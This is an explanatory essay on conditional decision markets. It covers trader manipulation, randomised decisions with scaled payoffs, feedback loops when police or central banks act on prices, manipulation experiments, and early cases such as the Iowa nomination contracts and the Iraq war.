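Officials who want to know a policy's causal effect can sometimes choose the policy by lottery instead of waiting for a court ruling that happens to change it. A random choice reveals nothing about next year's crime or inflation. A lottery can also stop traders from profiting by misleading officials who always pick the option with the best price. But officials must then be willing to adopt the worse-looking option occasionally, and the less often they do so, the more they must pay traders when it happens. Police forces could often accept these conditions, but a central bank would find it much harder.

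### Profiting from the worse choice

Suppose a police chief will adopt whichever of two patrol plans seems more likely to bring burglaries below a target. The market puts plan A's chance of success at 80%, which is correct, and plan B's at 60%. One trader knows B's true chance is 75%. If the trader corrects B's price, the chief still adopts A, the exchange refunds all trades on B, and the trader earns nothing.

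The trader can do better by also pushing A's price down to 70%. The chief then adopts B, and the exchange refunds the trades on A, so the false move costs nothing. The trader is paid for correcting B, and the city gets a plan with a 75% chance of success instead of 80%. Under the logarithmic rule of Hanson's market maker, the expected gain is:

0.75 ln(0.75/0.60) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.40) = 0.050

That is $4.99 when the sponsor's scale *b* is 100. The trader doesn't care which plan the city adopts, so excluding people with an outside interest in the decision would not help.

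In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if a decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule (a formula that pays forecasters according to what happens) can make honest forecasting every trader's best strategy. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* to any decision method that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen.

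The trick is safe only for the last person to trade. A later trader who knows A's true chance can push its price back up to 80%, which leads the chief to adopt A after all. The second trader then expects to gain $2.57, and the first expects to lose the same amount.

### Giving every option a chance

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose that the decision maker choose by a lottery in which every option has some chance, though the best-priced option can have a probability close to 100%. The exchange then divides each payoff by the probability that the chosen option had. If plan B had a 5% chance and the lottery picks it, gains and losses on B are 20 times their usual size.

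In the example, suppose the plan with the higher price gets a 95% chance and the other gets 5%. A trader who corrects B now expects $4.99 whether B is the favourite or not, because the larger payoff exactly offsets the smaller chance. The false move on A is no longer free. Its expected cost is 0.026, or $2.57:

0.8 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.2) = −0.026

The trader's expected profit under different arrangements, with *b* = 100, is:

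| | Correct B only | Correct B and push A down |
|---|---|---|
| Chief always adopts the plan with the higher price | $0 | $4.99 |
| 95–5 lottery, ordinary payoffs | $0.25 | $4.61 |
| 95–5 lottery, payoffs divided by the chance | $4.99 | $2.41 |
| The same, but the chief ignores four out of five draws of the less likely plan | $1.00 | $4.68 |

A lottery with ordinary payoffs barely helps, because the trader still gains by making B the favourite. In the last row, the chief announces a 5% chance but allows only 1%. The payoffs are then too small for the true chance, so lying again earns the trader more than honesty.

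According to the theorem, a payment rule can make honest forecasting each trader's single best strategy, whatever the final prices, if and only if every option always has some chance of being chosen. One such rule divides the payoff from an ordinary scoring rule by the chance that the chosen option had of being selected. If option *a* has chance *d* and an honest forecast of it would earn *s* on average in an ordinary prediction market, the forecast earns *d* × (*s*/*d*) = *s* on average here. The trader therefore has the same expected payoff as in a set of ordinary prediction markets, one for each option, where no bets are cancelled.

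To see why every option needs some chance of being chosen, imagine two traders who disagree only about an option that will never be chosen. No possible outcome bears on their disagreement, so any given forecast has the same expected payoff for both. The same forecast is therefore best for both, but it can't match what both believe. Dynomight's later proof about refunded contracts uses a similar idea.

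*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and making the less likely ones worth more. Traders, like the students, don't need to know the chances. Officials can therefore set the lottery after seeing the final prices, as long as traders trust them to give every option some chance and to scale the payoffs correctly.

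The theorem assumes that traders care only about their average payoff and consider each trade on its own. Someone who plans to trade twice may still mislead others with the first trade and profit from correcting them with the second, as in an ordinary prediction market. Cautious traders may also dislike a bet that usually pays nothing and occasionally wins or loses 20 times the normal amount.

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) builds on the method with simulations in which software agents with separate information learn to forecast under these payment rules. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) combines a market with a vote. Participants first forecast each project's effect on outsiders, then buy votes at a steeply rising price. A lottery weighted by the votes and forecasts picks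 the project. Because forecast payoffs are divided by the project's chance of being picked, nobody can raise the expected reward for their forecasts by voting differently.

### A test with urns

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested how often people use the trick. They recruited people online and excluded the nearly half who failed a test of the rules. Participants were told whether each of two urns held 32 or 68 black balls out of 100. They then traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn, and a computer used the final prices to choose which urn to draw from. In the rounds where traders could earn more by distorting the prices than by trading honestly, distorting them paid about five times as much on average.

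In the first experiment, each person traded alone with a market maker. When the computer always chose the urn with the higher price, the worse urn had the higher price in 21.8% of rounds. When the computer chose at random, which made manipulation pointless, this happened in 18.9% of rounds. People manipulated prices, but this changed few decisions.

In an experiment by Teschner and colleagues, a lottery that favoured the higher price did not reduce manipulation, and it chose the worse urn in 40.2% of rounds. This is weak evidence against the remedy Chen and colleagues propose, because Teschner and colleagues don't mention dividing payoffs by each urn's chance of being chosen. Without that step, a lottery leaves most of the incentive to manipulate in place. Their lottery was also close to even. The worse urn had the higher price in 21.5% of those rounds, so the computer must have followed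 the higher price only about two-thirds of the time. A 95–5 lottery on the same prices would have chosen the worse urn in about 24% of rounds.

In the second experiment, pairs of participants traded in the same market, and Teschner and colleagues report that manipulation disappeared. That fits the idea that manipulation is safe only for the last trader, but the data are too imprecise to confirm it. Pricing errors were 0.6 points lower when prices decided the choice than when it was random, with a standard error of 5.0. In the first experiment, errors were about 7.8 points higher when prices decided, and the second experiment was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

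### How a lottery removes selection bias

Hanson agrees that prices conditional on random decisions would be free of selection bias. In the earlier interest-rate example, the price gap was +1.1 points because the bank usually raised rates when demand was strong. If the bank tosses a coin instead, a rise is equally likely whether demand is strong or weak:

inflation after a rise = 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.5%

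inflation after a hold = 0.5 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 3.0%

The gap is now −0.5, which is the true effect.

A lottery makes the prices trustworthy only for decisions made by lottery. Suppose the bank tosses a coin at 5% of meetings and decides as usual at the rest. If bets stand at every meeting, the gap is still about +1.0, because ordinary decisions outnumber random ones by 19 to 1. The exchange must therefore refund all bets on meetings where the bank decides as usual.

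Trades on each option then have only a 2.5% chance of counting. Traders can't change that chance by moving prices, so they have no reason to misrepresent their beliefs. But a correction worth $4.99 in an ordinary market would be worth 12 cents on average, so they would have little reason to trade unless the exchange multiplied payoffs by 40.

The lottery that Chen and colleagues propose avoids this waste because it makes every decision, so every bet on the chosen option counts. But officials can then use their private information only by revealing it before trading ends or by openly setting the lottery's odds. If the chief secretly influences the result, selection bias and the incentive to lie both return.

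### The price of a small chance

Officials will want to give the option that looks worse as small a chance as possible. The sponsor's average cost doesn't change, since larger payoffs come up less often, but the worst case grows quickly. The table shows the most a sponsor could lose on an unlikely option whose market opened at 50%, and what the trader in the example would lose if the lottery picked plan B and it failed. Both use *b* = 100:

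| Chance of the option | Payoffs multiplied by | Sponsor's largest loss | Trader's loss if B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $139 | $94 |
| 5% | 20 | $1,386 | $940 |
| 1% | 100 | $6,931 | $4,700 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $69,315 | $47,000 |

These figures are for a very small market. A sponsor who wanted to attract serious research might set *b* at 10,000, which would make every loss 100 times larger. The trader would also have to deposit enough to cover the possible loss, even though the expected gain is the same in every row.

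In Chen and colleagues' formula, the smallest chance a sponsor can afford is the largest payment before scaling divided by the budget. With *b* = 100 and a budget of $10,000, it is 69.31 / 10,000, or about 0.7%. As the chance approaches zero, the sponsor's possible loss grows without limit.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a version in which people buy shares. A share in "B succeeds" might cost 60 cents. If the lottery has a 5% chance of picking B, the share pays $20 if B is picked and succeeds, and nothing otherwise, with no refund if the lottery picks A. A buyer who thinks B has a 75% chance of success values the share at 0.05 × 0.75 × $20 = 75 cents, as in an ordinary market, and cannot lose more than the 60 cents.

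The sponsor takes on the risk instead. If it sells 1,000 of these shares for about $600 in total, it may have to pay out $20,000. It doesn't know in advance how many shares people will buy, so no fixed deposit can guarantee payment.

Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that the sponsor buy insurance. In this example, an insurer could promise to pay $20,000 if the lottery picks B. At a 5% chance, that promise is worth $1,000, which the sponsor would pay with the $600 from traders and $400 of its own. The sponsor could then lose no more than $400. A real insurer would charge more than $1,000, but it could easily verify the risk because a public lottery has known odds.

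Money doesn't solve the credibility problem. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks a market which of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. With a lottery, the manager would have to risk hiring the slower one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". *Carroll Mechanisms* by Brown and McCormick (2026) still describes using such markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

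If officials only want to know which option to choose, they can avoid the lottery by paying a single expert according to the result. A city could offer a criminologist a bonus that grows as burglaries fall and adopt whichever plan the criminologist recommends. Chen and colleagues showed that this can give the expert a reason to recommend the option the decision maker would prefer. However, this method draws on only one person's knowledge and gives no honest estimate of what would have happened under the other plan.

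### Patrols by lottery

A police force can use a lottery fairly easily when it has too few officers to cover every place that might benefit. If a city has 80 blocks with many burglaries but only enough officers for extra patrols on 40, the chief can draw the 40 at random. Each block has a 50% chance of being chosen, so payoffs only need to double, and the chief doesn't have to adopt a plan that looks worse for the whole city.

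But this is already a randomised trial, which can measure the effect without any traders. If each block has 20 burglaries a year and the extra patrols prevent a quarter of them, the blocks without extra patrols will have about 800 burglaries and the others about 600. Chance would typically shift the difference of 200 by about 37 (the square root of 1,400, if burglaries are independent). Differences between blocks would add more noise, but one year would probably be enough to show a fall this large.

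A market could forecast the trial's result, which would help if the city had to decide immediately. Otherwise, the city would do better to wait for the result. In the trial, burglars who move from patrolled blocks to unpatrolled ones make the patrols look more effective than they are. The city could reduce this problem by assigning whole districts at random, but with only a few districts, chance would affect the result much more. A market on citywide burglaries would include displaced crime, but the lottery would have to choose between plans for the whole city. If the wrong plan means 200 extra burglaries, giving it a 5% chance adds ten burglaries on average.

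Markets are more useful when a city has more ideas than it can afford to test. It could open markets on 20 proposed trials, run one chosen at random, and refund the bets on the other 19. Payoffs would need to be 20 times as large to give traders the same expected reward. But because only one market's bets would be settled without a refund, the exchange could let people use the same deposit in all 20. The city would get 20 forecasts for the cost of one trial plus the subsidy to traders, and could then use the forecasts to choose what to test next.

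Legislatures could do something similar with programmes they introduce gradually, by drawing lots for which counties go first, but they could hardly use a lottery to decide whether to carry out executions.

### Interest rates by lottery

A central bank has one policy rate for the whole economy, so it can't try a rate in some places and not others. It would have to set the rate by lottery at some meetings. With a 5% chance at each of its eight meetings a year, the FOMC would hold a lottery about once every two and a half years.

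Choosing at random between holding interest rates and moving them a quarter point need not do much harm, because the effect is small and the FOMC could reverse it at the next meeting. But if people knew that a rise came from a lottery and expected the FOMC to undo it, long-term interest rates would hardly move, and the rise would have even less effect than an ordinary one. Choosing at random between whole interest-rate paths or policy rules would have effects large enough to measure, but a bad draw could put many people out of work.

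A trial of quarter-point interest rate moves would take far too long to measure their effect on inflation. In the Fed's FRB/US model, such a move changes inflation by at most 0.02 percentage points, while other shocks typically shift it by about 0.9 points over three years. The FOMC would need about 30,000 random decisions, or nearly 4,000 years of meetings, for the effect to be twice its standard error. A market could produce an estimate before the first random decision, but traders would have to base it on existing models and past data, because no realistic number of lotteries would show whether they were right.

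A central bank could most easily defend a lottery that it used only when members thought two options were about equally good. The FOMC would then expect little harm from tossing a coin, and payoffs would only need to double. Members would have to announce the tie before trading closed, so that traders could take it into account under both options. The price gap would be free of selection bias, but it would apply only to close decisions, and the FOMC would have to admit publicly that it was making them by coin toss.

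## What happens when officials act on the prices and traders know it?

A lottery's result doesn't depend on the market's forecast, but officials who watch a market will usually respond to it. If the market forecasts a rise in burglary, the police chief sends more officers, and traders allow for this when they bet. This creates a feedback loop, because the price forecasts an outcome that depends on how officials respond to the price. Officials can still learn from the price if they know how strongly traders expect them to respond. But the stronger that response, the harder the price is to interpret and the more an outsider can gain by manipulating it.

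### A 3% forecast that means 10%

Henderson and colleagues illustrate the loop with an ordinary market, with no refunds, on burglary in the north of a city. Burglary there would rise by 10% if the police did nothing new. Traders expect the chief to see their forecast and send more officers, so they predict a rise of only 3%. If the chief assumes burglary will rise by 3% without new action and does little, it will rise by more than that. The chief has to infer from the 3% forecast that burglary would rise by 10% without new action, and send as many officers as traders expected, which brings the rise down to 3%.

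If traders thought the police would never respond, the price would show the full 10%. If they thought the police would keep moving officers until every district had the same burglary rate, the market would forecast equal rates everywhere, whatever the underlying conditions in each district. The forecasts could be accurate in each case, but it would be hard to work out what they imply for policy.

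The appendix to *Predicting Crime* turns this into a small model:

*Y* = *x* − *V*

Here *Y* is the crime rate, *x* the underlying pressure towards crime and *V* the police response, all measured as differences from their usual levels. One unit of *V* prevents one unit of crime. The police rely on a conventional forecast, which equals *x* plus an error *f*, and on the market price *P*:

*V* = *β*(*x* + *f*) + *γP*

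The weights *β* and *γ* show how strongly the police respond to each. Traders see *x* with an error *h*, and the price is their best estimate of crime given what they see:

*P* = E[*Y* | *x* + *h*]

In the simplest case, the police ignore the conventional forecast (*β* = 0) and traders see *x* exactly (*h* = 0). Traders then know what crime will be, so *P* = *Y* = *x* − *γP*, which gives:

*P* = *x* / (1 + *γ*)

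A 10% problem produces a 3% price if 1 + *γ* = 10/3, or *γ* ≈ 2.33. This means the police prevent about 2.33 points of burglary for each percentage point in the forecast. A 3% forecast therefore leads them to prevent seven points, leaving 10 − 7 = 3, as traders predicted.

In the general case, the price is some multiple *k* of what traders see, *P* = *k*(*x* + *h*). The best forecast uses *k* = E[(*x* + *h*)*Y*] / E[(*x* + *h*)²]. Let σx, σf and σh be the standard deviations of *x*, *f* and *h*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two forecast errors. Substituting for *Y* gives:

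*k* = [(1 − *β*)σx² − *βρ*σfσh] / (σx² + σh²) − *γk*

Collecting the terms in *k* gives the model's main result:

*P* = (*x* + *h*) · [(1 − *β*)σx² − *βρ*σfσh] / [(σx² + σh²)(1 + *γ*)]

Suppose the evidence that traders have points to a 10% rise. With invented values of 10 for σx and 5 for σf and σh, the price shrinks as each complication is added:

| Added assumption | Price |
|---|---|
| Traders see *x* exactly and the police do not respond | 10% |
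| Traders see *x* with error | 8% |
| The police offset half of the rise in their own forecast (*β* = 0.5) | 4% |
| The two forecasts share some errors (*ρ* = 0.5) | 3.5% |
| The police also respond to the price (*γ* = 1) | 1.75% |

The police would have to multiply 1.75% by 5.7 to get back to 10%, and they could find that multiplier only by estimating every quantity in the formula.

Henderson and colleagues conclude that the price will rise with underlying crime as long as *γ* is not infinite, but their formula also requires *β* not to be too high. With the values in the table, the price falls as underlying crime rises once the police offset more than 89% of the rise in their own forecast. Real increases in crime then barely change burglary, but a false alarm that misleads both traders and police brings in officers who aren't needed and so reduces burglary. Traders who see alarming evidence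 therefore lower their forecast.

### Misreading the response

In the simple model, the police can recover *x* exactly from any price by multiplying it by 1 + *γ*. Real prices contain errors, though, and the police multiply those too. The table shows what happens when the underlying rise is 10% and thin trading leaves the price half a percentage point off:

| *γ* | Correct price | Burglary prevented | Resulting error in the estimate of *x* |
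|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 points | 0.5 points |
| 1 | 5% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 2.33 | 3% | 7 points | 1.7 points |
| 9 | 1% | 9 points | 5 points |
| 99 | 0.1% | 9.9 points | 50 points |

A police force that prevents nearly all of any forecast rise therefore gets almost no usable information from the market.

The police also have to know what traders believe about them. Suppose a new chief assumes that traders expect *γ* = 2.33, multiplies the price by 3.33 and sends enough officers to offset 70% of the result. The underlying rise is again 10%:

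| *γ* that traders expect | Price | Chief's estimate of *x* | What happens to burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 33% | Falls 13% |
| 1 | 5% | 17% | Falls 2% |
| 2.33 | 3% | 10% | Rises 3% |
| 4 | 2% | 6.7% | Rises 5% |

If traders underestimate the chief's response, the city sends too many officers to the north and leaves other districts short. If they overestimate it, the city sends too few. Traders would learn from their losses, but only once a year, because crime figures are annual, and the next chief may behave differently. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a department could announce a target for burglary and a set way of responding when the forecast is above or below it. This would make the response easier for traders to predict.

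A chief who works out that the underlying rise is 10% may want to prevent all of it, not just seven points. That would work once, but the next time traders would expect burglary to stay flat, so the price would show no rise for the chief to respond to.

### When a central bank targets the market's forecast

Central banks face an extreme form of this problem because they want to bring inflation all the way back to target. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) studied a central bank that sets policy using private inflation forecasts, including those implied by asset prices. They found that if the bank strictly targets such forecasts, there is usually no rational expectations equilibrium, meaning no set of beliefs that would prove correct if everyone held them.

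A simple case shows why. Suppose only traders know about a surge in demand, and the bank will fully offset any surge that prices reveal. The inflation price will then be wrong whether it rises or stays at 2%. If it rises, the bank acts, inflation stays at 2%, and anyone who bought at the higher price loses money. If it stays at 2%, the bank does not act, inflation rises, and anyone who sold at 2% loses money.

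Bernanke and Woodford also found that less strict rules based on forecasts are especially likely to allow several sets of self-consistent beliefs. Inflation could then depend on which set people hold. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank ultimately needs an explicit model of the economy.

The economist Greg Mankiw thought the circularity was harmless. In July 2006 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Fed had raised rates partly because markets expected it to. In a blog post that month, *How to Decentralize Monetary Policy* (2006), Mankiw proposed making this a rule. The Fed would follow the path for interest rates that the market expected, as long as the market also expected inflation to be on target. If the market expected inflation above target, the Fed would set a slightly higher path, and if it expected inflation below target,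 a slightly lower one.

Traders would realize that the Fed was acting on their forecasts, and Mankiw considered that ideal. They would come to expect inflation on target, so their inflation forecast would stop moving, but the Fed could still learn from their interest-rate forecast how to hit the target.

The rule is weakest when traders are wrong about interest rates. Suppose inflation will stay at 2% only if the policy rate goes to 4%, but most traders think 3% is enough. The inflation forecast is on target, so the Fed sets the rate at the 3% traders expect. A trader who knows better can bet on higher inflation, but if that bet moves the price, the Fed raises rates and the profit disappears. The rule works only if someone moves the inflation price anyway, or if traders can earn enough by predicting the Fed's next move.

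In 1995 Sumner suggested using the price of a nominal GDP contract as a guide, and he accepts the criticism of that idea. In an exchange at Cato Unbound (2009), he points out that Bernanke and Woodford also offered a solution, which was to ask traders what policy setting would achieve the target. He says his own proposals of 1989 and 2006 do this, as does a 1994 proposal by the economist Kevin Dowd. In the burglary model, this would mean asking traders how many patrols would keep burglary at its usual level. Their answer would rise one for one with *x*, however strongly the chief planned to respond.

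Sumner's separate auction for each possible policy rate is the clearest way to ask traders about the effects of each rate. Hanson told Sumner that he preferred this version. Sumner still favours letting trades move the monetary base directly, because an auction over interest rates fails if even a rate of zero is too high to meet the target. In *Some Final Thoughts* (Cato Unbound, 2009), Hamilton maintained that the quantity of contracts traded can't guide monetary policy, and preferred to treat nominal GDP growth as one indicator among many.

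### Why traders may hold back

When officials respond to prices, they can also change how much traders are willing to bet on what they know. Bond and Goldstein (2011), in *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, modelled a government that decides whether to support a firm, such as a bank, after seeing the firm's share price and some private information. They note that before the rescues of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Citigroup and General Motors, much of the trading was speculation about what the government would do.

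Each trader in the model buys an amount equal to the expected gain per share divided by both the variance of the share's value and the trader's aversion to risk. If the government uses its own information to help weak firms, it reduces that variance, so traders bet more on what they know. If it relies on the price instead, this benefit disappears, because traders already see the price when they trade.

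The burglary market works the same way. Suppose police analysts see the underlying trend perfectly and the police offset half of it. A trader's expected gain per contract halves, but the variance falls to a quarter of its previous level, so the trader buys twice as many contracts. This keeps the trader's total expected gain the same, but traders don't have that protection when the police have no analysts.

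Bond and Goldstein conclude that a government planning a moderate corrective action should commit to using prices somewhat less than will seem best once it has seen them. It could do this by appointing an official who is overconfident about their own information. Good internal forecasts also become more valuable, because they improve both the decision and the price. When a policy amplifies the original problem, as closing weak banks does, the result reverses and relying on prices encourages trading. Adding securities doesn't reliably help and can make prices less informative overall.

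Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, asks when such prices can reveal information. For example, a weak bank's bond might be worth $60, or $95 if the regulator guarantees it. If traders sell at $60, the regulator sees the weakness and grants the guarantee, so the sellers lose. If they buy at $95, the regulator sees no need to act, so the buyers lose. Siemroth calls this a self-defeating prophecy.

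In Siemroth's model, a price can be informative only if the asset's value, after the official responds, still moves in one direction as underlying conditions improve. A police force that offsets 70% of any rise meets this condition because burglary still rises when *x* does, but a force that offsets the whole rise does not. Random trading can sometimes keep the market working when the condition fails, because officials then learn only part of what traders know and traders can still profit from the rest. Siemroth also finds that using prices tends to work better for policies with small effects on the asset's value, which favours quarter-point rate decisions, although their effects are hard to see in prices for other reasons.

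The two models differ on whether officials should publish what they know. Bond and Goldstein find that publishing the government's information about the firm weakens trading, because traders lose their advantage, but that publishing its policy goal strengthens trading. Siemroth finds that officials whose policies have large effects should publish their information before trading, because traders otherwise face too much risk from the decision itself. Publishing the Fed's staff forecast before a meeting would reduce selection bias, but by Bond and Goldstein's reasoning it might also give traders less reason to do their own research.

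These are theoretical results. In the urn experiments by Teschner and colleagues, prices guided a choice, but the choice could not change the number of black balls in either urn, so the experiments did not test this loop.

### How far conditional contracts escape the loop

Henderson and colleagues sketch a burglary contract that cancels all bets if patrols change. This does not remove the loop, because patrols are more likely to stay the same when crime does. Suppose traders think burglary pressure is equally likely to rise by 10% or stay the same, and the chief leaves patrols alone in 90% of quiet years but only 20% of bad ones. The chance of a bad year, given that patrols don't change, is 0.10 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 18%. Because of this selection bias, the contract forecasts a rise of 1.8%, although burglary would rise by 5% on average if the chief never changed patrols.

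Separate contracts for each named decision work better. If one branch fixes a patrol plan for the whole year, *V* is known in that branch, and the price rises one for one with *x*. The chief can then compare the branches without estimating *γ*. The remaining bias comes from what the choice of plan reveals, as in any conditional market.

The loop returns if officials can respond again after the first decision. Suppose *x* is 10%, the patrols prevent five points, and later in the year the city offsets 70% of any remaining rise by paying for overtime or moving detectives. Traders will forecast a rise of 3% without the patrols and 1.5% with them. The gap between the prices is then 1.5 points, although the patrols alone prevent five.

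This problem matters more for interest rates, because the FOMC can respond again at its next meeting. Markets conditional on a policy rule would avoid some of the problem, provided the FOMC followed the rule.

### Pushing the price to get a policy

Once officials act on a price, anyone who wants a particular policy has a reason to manipulate that price. A police union might want the overtime from extra patrols, and a bank's shareholders might want a bailout. They can lose money on their bets and still come out ahead if the policy is worth more to them than the loss.

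People have long tried to manipulate prices in election markets, including politicians who bet on themselves to look like winners. In the 2004 presidential race, someone tried to manipulate the market's prices for George W. Bush, but according to Henderson and colleagues, the attempt failed. In a laboratory market that Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter reported in 2006, some traders earned a bonus for higher prices. They bid more, but the other traders expected this and adjusted their offers, and prices remained about as accurate as in markets without the bonus.

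A manipulator can even attract better-informed traders. Henderson and colleagues point out that people with good information need someone to win money from, usually uninformed traders. They can also win money from a union that buys at the wrong price, provided they notice and have enough money to bet against it.

A large field experiment gave less reassuring results. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people traded in the site's own currency and could turn winnings into charitable donations. They randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. The raised and lowered groups therefore started about ten points apart. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

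No push could cost more than the equivalent of about $2. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, where they made four-point pushes that cost $15.72 on average. Other traders again reversed part of the change, but prices pushed up stayed above prices pushed down for as long as the researchers followed them.

They attribute this to traders learning from prices. In a simulation with 11 traders who stick to their own beliefs, about 40% of a five-point push disappears, and the rest remains because the traders have limited money. If traders instead adopt the market price as their belief, nobody corrects the push. In an earlier experiment by Colin Camerer, the effect of large racetrack bets vanished within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled those bets before the race, and regular bettors probably agreed more closely on what the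 odds should be.

Some markets recovered faster than others. The table shows how much of the push had disappeared after a week:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, another forecasting site, had the same question | 47% | 23% |
| More traders than the median market | 33% | 17% |
| High trading volume in the previous day | 51% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent volume was significant at the usual 5% level, and Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random. Still, the pattern fits their model. The average market had 27 traders, so the results apply better to a small market on a city's burglaries than to a busy one on interest rates. The pushes were also small enough to look plausible, and larger ones might have drawn more attention.

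### Why conditional markets may be easier targets

Splitting a question by policy leaves fewer traders in each market and gives them less reason to correct a mistake. Suppose a true probability is 50% and a manipulator moves it to 60% using Hanson's market maker. With the sponsor's scale *b* at 100, the manipulator expects to lose:

100 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4)] = $2.04

Whoever moves the price back expects to gain the same amount. If the bet has only a 40% chance of standing, the expected gain falls to 82 cents. Raising *b* to 10,000 makes the manipulation 100 times as expensive, but $204 is still little to a union that wants a year of overtime. Refunds also make manipulation cheaper, because the union loses nothing on false bets about the plan the chief rejects.

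Small price gaps make this worse. In the earlier example, inflation contracts cost $27.20 if the FOMC cuts rates and $27.00 if it holds. Pushing the hold price up by 21 cents, less than 1%, would make holding appear to bring more inflation than cutting. In an ordinary market, officials may magnify the distortion. A chief who multiplies prices by 3.33 would mistake a one-point push for a 3.3-point change in underlying burglary.

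Henderson and colleagues consider worries about manipulation and sabotage overblown. They argue that a criminal would be foolish to risk prison for the hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake, that one person's crimes barely change a city's total, and that officials could watch for suspicious trades. This is convincing about burglars who might commit crimes to win bets, but less so about people who want a policy adopted, because small stakes also make it cheap for them to move prices.

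Officials who both trade and decide may also vote to make their trades profitable. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, modelled two people who may trade before voting, with a contract that pays according to the average vote. The first can push the price partway towards "yes", leaving enough profit for the second to push it the rest of the way. Both then vote yes and collect from the market maker, whatever they privately believed. In one case with a standard payment rule, the first trader sets the price at 75% in this way unless the second person has less than about a 5% chance of trading. This is a worst case, since each person controls half of the result, and a member of a 12-person committee would have less power. But it is a reason for caution about letting insiders trade to reduce selection bias.

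Officials could also wait to see whether a price change lasts. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) proposes judging a price move partly by how long it lasts and how many traders are behind it. After a presidential debate in June 2024, the price of a contract on a Trump victory jumped by 11 points, but only two points of that gain remained four hours later. A similar jump after the assassination attempt on Trump that July lasted. This test would catch a brief surge of buying, but not pushes like Rasooly and Rozzi's, which contained no information and were still visible after 60 days. Where officials have a separate forecast, comparing the price with it is a better check.

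## What have markets shown so far about the effects of policy?

Most of the prices discussed so far were hypothetical. Real markets have produced a handful of estimates of a decision's effects, and the truly conditional ones were about presidential nominations. Researchers used ordinary contracts to study a war, a tax plan and interest rates, and inferred the effects from prices that moved together. They could later check many of the forecasts but not the estimated effects, because only one of the options happened in each case.

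### Iowa's contracts on nominations

In February 1996 the Iowa Electronic Markets opened contracts on how Bill Clinton and each possible Republican opponent would divide the vote. They worked like the later contracts on Kerry and Edwards. In 2003 Berg and Rietz described the 1996 contracts as the only known large-scale conditional decision markets.

Only the contracts on Bob Dole can be checked, because he won the nomination. From February 4 to March 13, when his last serious rival left the race, their prices implied an average Clinton lead of 5.2 percentage points. Clinton's actual lead in the two-party vote was 9.2 points. A four-point error in the lead is a two-point error in each candidate's share, so the market overestimated Dole's share by two points about eight months before the election. Kerry's contract was about as accurate in 2004. Its January price implied 50.1% of the two-party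 vote, and Kerry received 48.8%.

But a party choosing a nominee needs to know how much better one candidate would do than another, and nobody can check that because only one is nominated. In 1996, prices implied that the other Republicans would beat Clinton by an average of 0.9 points, about six points better than Dole. The contracts on those candidates expired worthless when Dole won the nomination. Selection bias may explain some of the gap, as it may have for Edwards in 2004.

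Berg and Rietz add that at least one alternative to Dole always looked stronger. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the forecasts for the others swung much more widely than Dole's, and the highest of several erratic forecasts will usually beat one steady forecast even if all the candidates are equally strong. By early March, Dole's chance of the nomination was above 90%, so the forecasts for the others were calculated by dividing by their very small chances of nomination.

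They also tried to work out how Colin Powell, the retired general, would have done. This time they had no conditional contracts, only one on whether the Republican convention would formally consider Powell and another on whether Clinton would win the election. Over 137 days around Powell's decision not to run, they found:

Clinton's chance = 45.3% − 0.044 × Powell's chance

Clinton's chance would therefore fall to about 41% if Powell were certain to be considered. Berg and Rietz conclude that Powell would have been a strong candidate, but most of the evidence comes from November 8, 1995, when Powell withdrew and Clinton's price jumped. Changes in the two prices had a correlation of −0.39 with that day included and only −0.14 without it. The jump is an event study with a single event, and it shows that traders thought Powell's withdrawal helped Clinton, but not whether they were right.

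### The price of a war

The best-known attempt to measure the effects of a government decision in advance used an ordinary Tradesports contract, with no refunds, that paid $100 if Saddam Hussein lost power by the end of June 2003. In *Using Markets to Inform Policy*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009) treated the contract's price as a measure of the chance of war and compared it with oil and share prices. They had circulated their estimates before the invasion, so they could not adjust them to fit what happened.

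When the chance of war rose by ten percentage points, the price of oil rose by about $1 a barrel and the S&P 500 index of US shares fell by about 1.5%. By the event-study formula, a rise from no chance of war to certainty would add $10 a barrel to the price of oil and cut share prices by 15%. Oil futures prices suggested that traders expected the increase in the oil price to fade quickly.

The average hid a wide range of possible outcomes. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, used share options, whose prices depend on how far the market might move, to estimate the chances:

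| Fall in US share prices because of war | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15% | 70% |
| 15 to 30% | 20% |
| More than 30% | 10% |

The average fall is about 14%, using the midpoints of the first two ranges and 40% for the worst one. Roughly three-fifths of that comes from the two worse outcomes, which together had a 30% chance. Even if investors had judged the risks perfectly, the war would probably do less damage than the average.

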